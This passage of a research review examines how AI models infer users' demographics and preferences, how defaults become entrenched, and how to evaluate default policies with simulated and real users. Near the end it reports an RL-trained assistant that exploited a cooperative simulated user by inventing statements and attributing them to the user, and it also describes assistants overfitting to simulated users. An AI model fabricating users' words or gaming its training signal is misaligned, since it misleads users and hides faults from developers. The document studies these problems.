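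In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) drew on the same questions to test three models, including GPT-5.2, with 14.8 million prompts. When names or earlier conversations signalled race, Black and White users got almost the same answers on average. Dialect and explicit labels such as "User is a Black male" often produced a gap, but not always in the same direction. With GPT-5.2, some cues made the legal advice more favourable to Black users and others made it less favourable. The type of cue affected the answers more than the race it signalled. A company that tests its assistant with names alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it treats everyone alike.

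Weeber and colleagues also found that explicit labels produced larger differences than subtler cues. These labels are rare in real conversations, so tests that use them probably exaggerate the differences most users experience.

Wording, unlike a label, is present in every request. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) wrote two new versions of 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version made greater use of features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we" instead of "I". Requests in that version tended to get plainer, less formal drafts. Adding a man's or woman's name had no effect.

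The four models, which included GPT-4, were old, and a plainer email can be a better one. But a less formal job application may put the applicant at a disadvantage, and the applicant cannot know that "maybe" was the reason. The style of the request explained only part of the difference. The effect also reaches men who write this way, so it comes partly from how models respond to tentative requests.

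### Language and country

Language is a stronger cue than a name, but it identifies a country poorly. A question in Spanish about sick pay could come from Madrid, Mexico City or Miami. In the tests of *LUCid* (2026), models with no information about the user mostly assumed a US or Western location, without telling the user. *Location Not Found* (2026) tests for such defaults in 12 languages and 49 locales, using 44 questions whose answers vary by place, such as who the first president was.

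*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested how language affected advice to go to an emergency room. Each figure in the table is the share of 30 replies that recommended going.

| Language | No location given | User says they are in the US |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

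The large jumps suggest that, in most languages other than English, the model had been answering as if the user were in another country. Language seems to have affected the advice in some other way too, because even with a US location stated, the rate for Chinese was more than twice the rate for English. Telling the assistant where the user is therefore doesn't fully solve the problem.

For questions about tax, employment, immigration and similar matters, *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) recommends saying that the rules vary and asking where the user is. An assistant that has to answer before it knows the country should briefly cover several countries or begin by naming the one it has assumed. The paper also warns that frequent questions can burden newcomers and international students, who may not know the official terms. They can answer "Which country do you live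 in?" more easily than a question about their residence status for tax purposes.

### Which cues to use

A designer can ask of any cue whether the right answer would change if that fact about the user were different. Using the user's country to answer a tax question passes this test, as does using the word "lumbar" to choose a vocabulary. Using a name to choose a salary recommendation fails, because a person's name seldom affects the correct answer to anything. The result can depend on the request, since a user's sex matters to some medical questions but not to a request for project ideas.

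In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) count adapting to a speaker's age or gender as appropriate only if the speaker asks for it. They note that some other benchmarks reward models for adapting unasked. The eight speech models they tested could often tell a speaker's age or gender, but most were poor at using this information on request. The models still made stereotyped choices about women and elderly people when nobody had asked, even when they received a transcript instead of the voice.

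The strict rule of ignoring cues works badly for users who don't think to state their needs. A nine-year-old who asks how volcanoes work, for example, is unlikely to think to request an answer suited to a child. Without cues, the assistant also falls back on the population default, which suits the majority, so a rule meant to protect minorities can leave them with answers written for other people. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that some demographic personalisation can maximise users' expected benefit, but they note that names are an unreliable guide to who someone is.

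Some of these guesses would be less risky if the assistant stated its assumption. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that chatbots made racially stereotyped recommendations whether or not users had revealed their identity on purpose, and obscured this in their replies. They argue that a chatbot should say when a user's identity has influenced a recommendation. An assistant can easily say "I've assumed you live in the US", and the user can easily correct it. Choosing a restaurant because of someone's name is more like guessing recipes from a user's clothes, because stating the assumption only adds to the offence.

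## Whether early defaults become fixed

A poor first guess about a user does little harm if the assistant drops it within a few conversations. But the user may adapt to the default and come to want it, or at least accept it. The system may also mistake the user's silence for approval and record the default as the user's preference, which changes the company's record of the user but not what the user wants. Adaptation and misread silence are hard to tell apart from outside, because in both cases the user keeps getting the default and doesn't object.

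### Why people keep a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three reasons why people stay with a default. One is inertia, since staying takes no effort and switching takes some. Chile, for example, made opting out of organ donation harder when it replaced a tick box with a notarised statement. Asking an assistant for a different tone is much easier than visiting a notary, but the user first has to notice the tone and realise it could be different.

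People also read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. A patient who gets five plain sentences about back pain may conclude that patients need no more than that. This effect is weaker when people distrust the designer.

The remaining reason is loss aversion. People judge a change against what they already have, and they mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining something of equal value. Suppose a user values clinical detail at 1 and reassurance at 0.8, can have only one of them, and counts losses double. If the assistant starts with reassuring answers, switching to detailed ones feels like 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. If it starts with detailed answers, switching to reassuring ones feels like 0.8 − 2 × 1 = −1.2. The user would therefore keep either default, although they would have chosen detail if they had started with neither.

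### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons, covering 73,675 people, between a group that had to opt out of something and a group that had to opt in. Making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The effect varied widely. The default significantly raised uptake in 46 comparisons, had no significant effect in ten, and lowered uptake in two.

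Defaults worked better when they seemed to convey a recommendation or represent the status quo. Ease of switching made no measurable difference, but few of the studies varied it, and the analysis relied on two coders' judgements of which factors applied in each study.

Journals tend to publish studies that find an effect, which can inflate an average like this. Jachimowicz and colleagues' own check suggested instead that eight studies with large effects were missing, and adding estimates for them raised the average to 0.80. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) applied a newer correction to a larger collection of studies on nudges, which are changes to the way a choice is presented. The correction lowered the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the average fell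 from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The paper gives no corrected figure for defaults alone, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence on structural nudges undecided.

Some nudges could work well even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the same correction implies a wide spread of true effects, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the effects followed a bell curve with that spread, centred on 0.04, three nudges in ten would have an effect above 0.2 and nearly half would backfire. Yet 91% of the estimates in the collection are positive. Either researchers left many failures unpublished, or the bell curve is the wrong shape and most nudges do a little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. Replication Index argues that the data can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a designer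 can learn very little from the average about whether users will get stuck with short answers.

Studies that follow people for longer tend to find smaller effects from defaults. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) compared about 118,000 employees hired shortly before or after nine firms introduced automatic pension saving. Extrapolating from the first year under optimistic assumptions, they estimated that the policies raised saving by 2.6% of income, but the full calculation gave 0.6%. Part of the drop came from people leaving their jobs and cashing out their savings, which has no counterpart in a chat application. Another part came from employees without the default raising their contributions on their own and catching up.

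Many employees also rejected a default that would have raised their contributions every year. In 21 pension plans, only 43% accepted the first increase, 36% the second and 29% the third. Sunstein's comparison with pensions is therefore weaker evidence that defaults become permanent than it first seemed. But pensions involve a lot of money, and each annual increase gives people an occasion to reconsider, while nothing similar prompts them to reconsider how chatty their assistant is.

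In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) found that defaults had a larger effect when people decided quickly, and little or no effect when they took longer. People probably spend only a moment considering whether an answer has the right tone, so style defaults may persist more than the long-run pension results suggest.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

The predicted rating that a recommender system displays affects how much people say they like an item, whereas a pension default leaves them free to want something else. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) found in *Is seeing believing?* that users rated items closer to the prediction they were shown, whether or not it was accurate, although they could detect systems that manipulated the predictions.

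In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether this anchoring also happens when people have just watched something. They showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known comedy and told most of them that a recommender system had predicted their rating. The researchers had actually picked the number, either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. The table gives the average ratings. People who saw no prediction gave the episode an average of 3.22.

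| When and how people saw the prediction | Predicted 1.5 | Predicted 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before, from a system "in its early stages" | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

The prediction shifted ratings about as much when people saw it after the episode as before it, so it seems to have affected how they rated the show rather than how they experienced it. When the system was called experimental and its prediction tentative, the gap fell from 0.70 to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant. With about 30 people in each group, however, that drop could be due to chance. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), concludes that the effect depends on how reliable people think the system is.

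In another of the experiments, 61 people rated jokes after seeing a real system's predictions, some of which the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 points. On average, each point of distortion moved a person's rating by 0.35 points.

These ratings then go back into the system. Suppose someone would rate a joke 3 without seeing a prediction, but the system shows a prediction of 4 and they rate it 3.35. The prediction appears to be off by 0.65 when it is really off by 1, so the system's designers will think it more accurate than it is.

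Anchoring of this size would delay a correction but not prevent it. If the system replaced its estimate with the person's latest rating each time, its error would fall from 1 to 0.35, then to 0.12 and 0.04. This holds only while people keep giving ratings and their underlying taste doesn't change.

### Drift towards the assistant's suggestions

Writing assistants can influence opinions as well as scores. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side as people with no assistant. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

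*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people in total. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people didn't notice. The assistant's text had more influence as autocomplete than as something people only read, which suggests that working an idea into one's own sentence makes it more persuasive. Warning people about the bias, beforehand or afterwards, did not help.

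One explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that suggestions appearing mid-sentence interrupt people who are trying to recall their own ideas and lead them to judge whether they agree with the assistant's ideas instead. Someone who agrees with a suggestion may never find out what they would have written without it.

AI suggestions can also shift people's writing without deliberate bias. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, found in an experiment with 118 people in India and the US that AI suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), 47 people wrote with and without an AI suggestion. Their wording overlapped only slightly more with the AI's when they had seen the suggestion (0.108 compared with 0.093 on a scale from 0 to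 1). Most of the effect came from a task in which the AI gave a complete answer. When it gave only a scaffold to build on, people's writing moved towards the AI's in sentiment alone. An assistant that drafts first and adjusts later should therefore expect its drafts to influence the user's writing more than a question or an outline would.

Almost all of this evidence comes from single sessions on a subject the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed people for much longer. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 participants used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Participants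 who instead had one openly persuasive conversation at the end moved by 0.36. The covert effect showed no sign of building up in the weekly surveys.

The main reason is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% of the people in the covert group never saw a mention of basic income. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them. That is reassuring about political opinions but less so about style, because every answer has a length and a tone, so users encounter the default in every session.

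In a side experiment on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either positive about it or balanced. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

### What ten silent sessions show

A recommender can at least use anchored ratings to correct its errors. Most users of an assistant never rate an answer, so the assistant may have to draw conclusions from the absence of complaints.

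Suppose 70% of users like the default, and the other 30% complain in 5% of their sessions. A new user has had ten sessions and never complained. Someone who dislikes the default stays silent for ten sessions with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If users who like it never complain, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{likes it} \mid \text{10 silent sessions}) = \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.95^{10}} \approx 0.80$$

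Out of 1,000 users, 300 dislike the default, and about 180 of those will not have said so after ten sessions. Ten sessions of silence therefore raise the probability that a user is satisfied with the default from 70% to only 80%.

Now suppose the designer assumed that unhappy users complain in 80% of sessions, perhaps because the testers did. The same silence then looks like overwhelming evidence:

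| Silent sessions | Probability that the user likes the default | The system's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 71% | 92% |
| 5 | 75% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 80% | over 99.99999% |
| 50 | 97% | effectively 100% |

After ten sessions, the system estimates the chance that this user dislikes the default at about one in 23 million, when the actual chance is one in five.

Such certainty makes the system discount a later complaint. Suppose even satisfied users complain in 1% of sessions, because they are in a bad mood or want something unusual. If the user objects in the eleventh session, the probability that they dislike the default should rise to 59%, which is enough to justify changing the default. The system that assumes frequent complaints would treat the objection as a fluke. It would need four objections in a row before it rated dislike as the more likely explanation, and few people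 would complain a fourth time after being ignored three times.

The correct figures are also a little optimistic, because they assume that every unhappy user will eventually complain. If half of the unhappy users never do, the probability that a silent user is happy cannot rise above 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 82%, even after two years of silence.

### Memories and training logs

If an assistant with a memory mistakes a user's silence for a preference, the mistake can last. Suppose it gives a therapist short, plain answers for ten sessions, gets no complaints, and stores the note "prefers short, plain answers". The assistant then keeps writing that way because of the note, and each further session without a complaint seems to confirm it. The therapist never sees a clinical answer, so they can't tell the assistant whether they would prefer one.

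The note also doesn't record where the preference came from. A later model that reads "Prefers short answers" can't tell whether the therapist asked for them or merely put up with them, and may apply the note to new tasks. For example, it may give the therapist a three-line plan for a two-week holiday because they didn't object to a three-line answer about ibuprofen.

Training on logged behaviour can fix a default for all users at once. In the example, 5% of the unhappy 30% complain in any one session, so the logs show no complaint in 98.5% of sessions. A developer who counts those sessions as successes will train the next model on data that make the default look almost perfect, though 30% of users dislike it. The logs also contain few examples of the alternative, because the assistant rarely wrote anything else. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) mentions earlier work on cultural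 "lock-in", in which generative models' outputs reinforce their own priors over time.

### When both sides adapt

The two processes can also affect each other, with the user drifting towards the assistant while the assistant learns from the user. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models this mathematically for writing style. In each round, the writer moves part of the way towards the assistant's style, and the assistant then moves part of the way towards what people write.

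Suppose 20% of a new user's phrases are formal and the assistant's default is 60%. The user has no firm preference and moves a tenth of the way towards the assistant each round, while the fully personalised assistant moves a fifth of the way towards the user. Under the model's update rules, they meet at 34%. If the default had been 10%, they would have met at 16%. In both cases, the assistant ends up matching the user perfectly and would score perfectly on any test of whether it fits their taste, even though its early default determined a large part of that taste.

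If the user does have a lasting preference, say 20%, and in each round aims halfway between it and the assistant's style, both eventually settle at 20%, whatever the default was. The default therefore has a permanent effect only on users who had no settled preference.

The effect of a default is harder to undo when users share an assistant, because it can't move towards all of them. Suppose two users prefer 20% and 80%, and each aims for the point halfway between their own preference and the assistant's style. With a fixed default of 60%, they settle at 40% and 70%. If the developer keeps retraining the assistant on both users' text, they settle at 35% and 65%. Retraining moves the shared norm to the midpoint of their preferences, but the users are still only half as far apart as their preferences.

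Thejaswi and colleagues tested the model only on simulated writers. The model is also about how people write, and people may adapt differently to how an assistant writes to them.

### Keeping a guess open to change

The easiest remedy is to record what the user said separately from what the system inferred. The system's memory of a user who is a therapist could then read "has not objected to short, plain answers in ten sessions; has never seen a clinical one", which would give the model a reason to offer a clinical answer. This note is longer, though, and a program that later condenses the memories may well shorten it to "prefers short answers". Stated preferences can also come from the default, since a user who says "keep it short, like last time" may have seen only short answers.

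The label also doesn't show how much weight to give a user's silence. To work that out, the company needs a realistic complaint rate, which it can estimate by asking some silent users whether they would like something different. If 20 of 100 say yes, the company can stop treating silence as proof that a user is satisfied.

Inferred preferences can also expire. Suppose each silent session counts for 10% less with every session that follows. The evidence then never exceeds ten sessions' worth, so the estimate for a silent user stays at or below 80%. But when the system assumed the wrong complaint rate, ten sessions were already enough to bring its estimate close to certainty, so expiry can't correct a bad assumption about how often people object. Expiry can also discard correct information. Someone who has told the assistant that they use a screen reader shouldn't have to repeat it every few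 months, which is a good reason to let guesses expire much sooner than things users have stated.

The assistant could instead vary its answers from time to time and see how the user reacts. For a silent user who likes the default with probability 80%, the default averages 0.8 on the payoff table's scale and the alternative 0.2, so trying the alternative once loses 0.6. If the reaction shows which answer the user prefers, every later answer gains 0.2, which makes up for the loss after three more sessions. But a user who says nothing about the default may also say nothing about the alternative, in which case the assistant loses 0.6 without learning the user's preference.

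If the user can answer a direct question, asking it leads to a much smaller loss (0.1 in the payoff table) than varying the answers. Variation makes more sense for preferences that people recognise only when they see them. The assistant can reduce the loss from variation by showing a short sample of the other version below the usual answer. Variation across users also helps the developer by putting alternatives into the logs. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes several prompting methods for getting more varied outputs from a model.

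A settings page that lists the assistant's assumptions would let users correct them directly. The therapist would see "Answer length: short (assumed)" and learn that the assistant had guessed and that other lengths exist. Most people will probably never open the page, so it can't be the only remedy, and the assistant could mistake a lack of edits for approval.

Displaying a guess can also anchor people to it. In the television experiment, people seemed to give less weight to a prediction from a system that called itself tentative, which supports labelling guesses as "assumed". The warnings about biased autocomplete had no such effect, perhaps because it is easier to discount a number on a screen than an idea one has already written into a paragraph. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that graphical ratings biased people less than numerical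 ones, though no design removed the bias completely.

### When a fixed default does little harm

A default that sticks need not be a problem. It mostly sticks for people who don't mind it much, since anyone with a strong preference has a reason to say so. Employees who wanted to save caught up without a default, and many who didn't want higher contributions refused them. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that defaults influence consumer choices more than environmental ones because people hold consumer preferences less strongly. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that students who enjoyed writing before they used AI tend to add their own thinking to its output, while those who struggled are more likely to use its text unchanged.

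This defence works only for people who believe speaking up would help. A therapist who thinks the assistant can't provide graded evidence may not ask for it, however much they want it.

A stable format is also useful in itself. A user who has learned that the warning signs always come last can find them quickly, but not if the assistant keeps rearranging its answers to test the user's taste. Thejaswi and colleagues accept that shared conventions can make writing clearer and easier to judge. But they show that people may conform too much, because each writer gains from sounding familiar and ignores what others would have gained from a distinctive voice.

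A deeper objection is that a new user may have no preference for the default to distort. Someone who has never used an assistant probably has no view on how many headings an answer should contain, and will form one by reading answers. Adomavicius and colleagues doubt that people have fixed preferences independent of the system, and treat a rating as something people construct when asked. If the user would have come to like either short or long answers depending on the default, neither is their true preference, and the system can't have misread it.

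The objection is plausible for headings, but it gives the designer more responsibility, because tastes that a default has formed can't be used to justify it. The designer can still ask which default better helps patients recall the warning signs, or which one people prefer after a fair trial of both. A fair trial must include more than one answer of the unfamiliar kind, since someone who has read short answers for a year will find the first long one tiresome.

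## How to evaluate a default policy

A default policy is harder to test fairly than two kinds of answer for one person. Under the policy, the assistant gives different people different answers and sometimes asks them questions, and this can help most people while failing the rest. The designer should choose the users and the measures before the test starts, because anyone who chooses them after seeing the results can usually find a population or a measure on which their preferred policy does best.

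### Fix the population first

A policy's average payoff depends on the mix of users in the test. With the payoff table's figures, asking beats the plain answer only if more than 10% of askers are experts. The plain answer would therefore score higher in a test with 5% experts, and asking would score higher in a test with 20%, even if both tests were run correctly.

Benchmark designers also shape the population by choosing which preferences to include. Bose and colleagues dropped attributes that appeared in at least 10% of tasks because they wanted to test the discovery of preferences specific to a task. They also dropped attributes that fewer than three users cared about because results from so few cases are unreliable. Both steps make sense for comparing ways of asking questions. But a default satisfies common preferences most easily and is most likely to miss rare ones, so a company that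 wants to know how its default will treat real newcomers should include both kinds in its evaluation.

The test should not include the people whose data was used to build the population prior, or the prior will look better than it is. Testing on users who arrived after the company collected that data is safer still, because a prior can go out of date.

### Three answers to compare with

The designer should compare the policy's answer to each request with the generic answer, the population-average answer and the oracle answer. The generic answer shows whether the policy beats ignoring the user. The population-average answer shows whether asking questions added anything to what the company already knew. Without that comparison, CAPE's five questions would have seemed far more useful than they were. The oracle answer shows how much room for improvement there was.

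One simulated user in Li and colleagues' work is Lan, a 70-year-old flower arranger in Hanoi who wants help with a percentages problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku's generic answer scored 2.82 out of 5. When instructed to find out Lan's preferences, the model asked whether to go step by step, then used its second question to check the wording of the problem. Its answer then scored 2.56. When given Lan's full profile, the model compared the students in the problem to flowers in a bouquet and scored 4.06. The share of oracle for asking is therefore (2.56 − 2.82) / (4.06 − 2.82), or about −21%.

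All three answers were mathematically correct, but the oracle answer scored only 3 out of 5 for depth of explanation. A real flower arranger might also find the reference to a bouquet patronising. The score can't reflect that reaction, because language models both wrote the profile and graded the answer.

### How a small gap inflates the score

The share of oracle divides by the gap between the oracle and the generic answer, so it becomes unreliable when that gap is small. Suppose the generic answer scores 3.0, the oracle 3.1 and the policy 2.95:

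$$100 \times \frac{2.95 - 3.0}{3.1 - 3.0} = -50$$

The policy lost 0.05 points on a five-point scale, a difference few readers would notice, but a score of −50 makes the loss look severe. If the oracle had scored 4.5, the same loss would have given a score of −3.3.

Chance can produce differences of this size. When Bose and colleagues repeated their CAPE tests 20 times, the standard deviation of its average score across runs was 0.01 to 0.04 points. A difference of 0.04 amounts to 40 percentage points when the oracle leads by 0.1, but only about 3 in Lan's case.

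The score is meaningless if the oracle does worse than the generic answer, perhaps because a long profile distracts the model. For example, if the generic answer scores 3.1, the oracle 3.0 and the policy 3.2, the share of oracle is −100, even though the policy beat both.

Averaging shares over tasks can let a task with little possible gain distort the overall result. Suppose that on a second task the generic answer scores 2.0, the oracle 4.0 and the policy 3.2, so the policy's share is 60. The average of −50 and 60 is 5, which makes the policy look almost useless. But its total gain over the two tasks is −0.05 + 1.2 = 1.15 points out of a possible 2.1, or 55%.

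The finding that 61 of the 210 scores in PrefDisco were negative is less affected by this problem, because a narrow gap changes the size of a negative score but not its sign. Chance can still change the sign, and 16 of the 61 scores are within five points of zero. An evaluation should report the raw scores, add up the gains before dividing, and omit the share of oracle wherever the oracle's lead is not clearly larger than the noise.

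### What to measure

The obvious measure is alignment, meaning how well an answer fits the user's profile. A language model usually grades alignment, and it might favour its own writing. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tested five models for this bias in grading documents and found no evidence of it. Developers should still compare a sample of the model's grades with grades from people.

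Task accuracy needs a separate score, since models that adapt their answers can get more problems wrong, as they did in PrefDisco.

To measure effort, Tsaknakis and colleagues have the assistant write a full answer after every question. The conversation stops at the first answer that satisfies all the user's hidden preferences, and they average the number of turns this takes. A failure counts as the maximum number of turns, which is ten for personalised questions. This average is hard to interpret without the success rate. A policy that always succeeds on turn 6 averages 6, and so does one that succeeds on turn 2 half the time and otherwise fails. The measure also makes the assistant look better than it would in real use, where no judge ends the conversation at the right moment.

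Turns are a crude measure of effort anyway, as the image study showed, so an evaluation should also record words and minutes.

Finally, the designer should calculate regret for each group as well as on average, and choose the groups in advance. If the designer compares two equally good policies on ten independent groups at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 40% chance that at least one group will show a significant difference by luck.

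### What simulated users make possible

Simulated users make it possible to measure regret, which depends on a complete list of the user's true preferences that real people can't supply. A simulated user can also start fresh with each policy, whereas a person who has answered one assistant's questions has already thought about their preferences before trying the next.

Simulation is also cheaper. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 collecting 909 conversations between people and assistants, and they estimated that simulation costs less than 3% as much as human evaluation.

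Their results are also the more encouraging evidence that simulation works. They had 107 people use nine models for mathematics tutoring or document writing and rate them. They then had GPT-4o simulate these users. With little information about each person, GPT-4o was wordier and more polite than the real users. Adding a profile of the person's knowledge, preferences and writing habits made it more realistic. The profile also raised the correlation between the ratings from simulated conversations and people's own ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing.

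These correlations are for averages over groups of conversations, such as one model at one level of difficulty, so they don't show that a simulated user can predict one person's rating. The profiles also came from the conversations that GPT-4o was imitating. Nobody has that information about a new user, so a simulation of one may be considerably less accurate.

### How simulated users differ from people

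*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order, using the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

Simulated users were easier to help than real people. They tended to give all the relevant details at once and seldom showed annoyance. Only 1% of the simulated users' messages written by GPT-4o were short, compared with 29% of people's. A test with users like these will tend to favour policies that ask questions, because the users answer fully and seldom object to being asked.

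Simulated users are also unreliable judges. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did and was more willing to use it again, but slightly harsher about whether the task had succeeded, so a designer can't correct its ratings by subtracting a fixed amount. The benchmark's automatic check had problems too, since people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successful.

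Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person can make it less realistic overall. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The errors also differ between groups of people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks from the same benchmark, chosen so that the agent succeeded with simulated users half the time on average. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American speakers of Standard American English, but only 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A test that used only simulated users would have missed most of this gap.

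Even the match for the first group is partly luck, because errors on easy and hard tasks cancelled out. Within a difficulty level, the success rate with simulated users was off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Some of this error probably comes from how the researchers chose tasks. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed in all five simulated runs, but an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. The choice of tasks can't explain the difference between the dialects, since both groups did tasks from the same pool.

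The choice of simulated user also affects the result. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. An evaluation with only one simulated user can't show whether its result depends on that user's habits.

None of these studies compared default policies, and a customer returning an order has a clearer goal than a user who may or may not like headings. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to check whether the ranking holds. To test a default policy, evaluators should recruit enough people for this second step from the minorities that the default might fail.

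### Training that exploits a simulated user

Differences between simulated and real users that are tolerable in a test can do more harm in training, because an assistant that practises with a simulated user for long enough may learn to please only that user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulated user they practised with. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person, and another was the same model after further training on real people's messages to chatbots.

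The assistant that practised with the role-playing model improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that model. But when people compared this assistant with the untrained one on writing tasks, they preferred it 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant that had practised with the more realistic user 58.1% of the time. The whole study included 283 people.

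An easy way to check for this problem is to test an assistant with a simulated user it didn't train with. With the more realistic user, the assistant trained on role-play scored 72.9 and the one trained with that user scored 82.5, so the check identified the better assistant. However, the untrained assistant scored 60.9, so role-play training still appeared to add 12 points, even though people had no clear preference for the assistant it produced. The same language models graded all these conversations, so testing with a second simulated user can't reveal a flaw in the grading.

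Training a simulated user on real messages doesn't guarantee that it will be realistic in other settings. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, which was trained on messages from real chatbot users, in a customer-service task. It resembled people less than most general-purpose models did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. They attribute this to trouble following complicated instructions, which matter more in this task than in open conversation.

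An appendix to Bose and colleagues' paper gives an example of exploitation by one of the reinforcement-learning systems they built to compare with CAPE. This system practised with a cooperative simulated user who elaborated on each answer, and it learned to attribute invented statements to the user. In one conversation it began, "You mentioned you have a social learning energy preference", although the user, a violin maker from Kraków, had said no such thing. It made up another statement in each of its next four questions.

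The simulated user answered one question and otherwise replied that it had no strong preference or that the assistant should decide. Because it never objected, the fault stayed hidden during training. A real user would probably notice and might stop trusting the assistant's memory. A designer can catch this particular fault by checking every "you mentioned" against the transcript, and can make it less likely by training with some users who contradict false statements.

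Training with simulated users can still teach an assistant skills that help real people, as it did for the image assistant that Pranav M R and colleagues trained. But their program randomly set a patience limit for some simulated users before the conversation, so good questions couldn't affect it. Real people stopped sooner with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had already explained enough. This kind of simulation can therefore improve an assistant's questions without accurately predicting how many of them people will answer.

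### Why live results mislead

A live test assigns new users at random to one of two policies and compares the results. The company should randomize by user rather than by message, since someone who gets short answers in the morning and long ones in the afternoon hasn't experienced either policy consistently.

Retention, the share of users who come back, is easy to measure but hard to interpret. People may return because their employer pays for the product or because their files are stored in it, while someone whose back pain goes away after one good answer may never return.

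Ratings are misleading if dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 800 patients rate the assistant 4.5 out of 5 and 200 therapists rate it 2.5, for an average of 4.1. If half the therapists leave, the average rises to 4.28, although nobody is happier. The company should therefore follow up with everyone it assigned to a policy, including those who left.

An average rating also hides how differently people experience the same assistant. Dou and colleagues compared pairs of people who had written about the same topic with the same model. In 78.5% of pairs, the two people gave different ratings for how the model conducted the conversation, and in 41.9% their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten.

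A low correction rate is an unreliable sign of a good default policy, because people often can't give useful feedback when an answer doesn't suit them, as Li and colleagues note, and many won't bother. A better policy may even receive more corrections. In the back-pain example, the average payoff rose from 0.84 to 0.92 when three quarters of therapists objected to the plain answer instead of a quarter. When therapists make up 20% of askers, the same change triples the correction rate, from 5% to 15%.

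A company should record whether a correction led to an answer the user accepted. It should also show an alternative to a random sample of silent users and then survey them.

### How many users a live test needs

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new default raises the share of users who correct the assistant from 10% to 12%. The usual formula for the number of users in each arm, meaning each of the two groups under comparison, is

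$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

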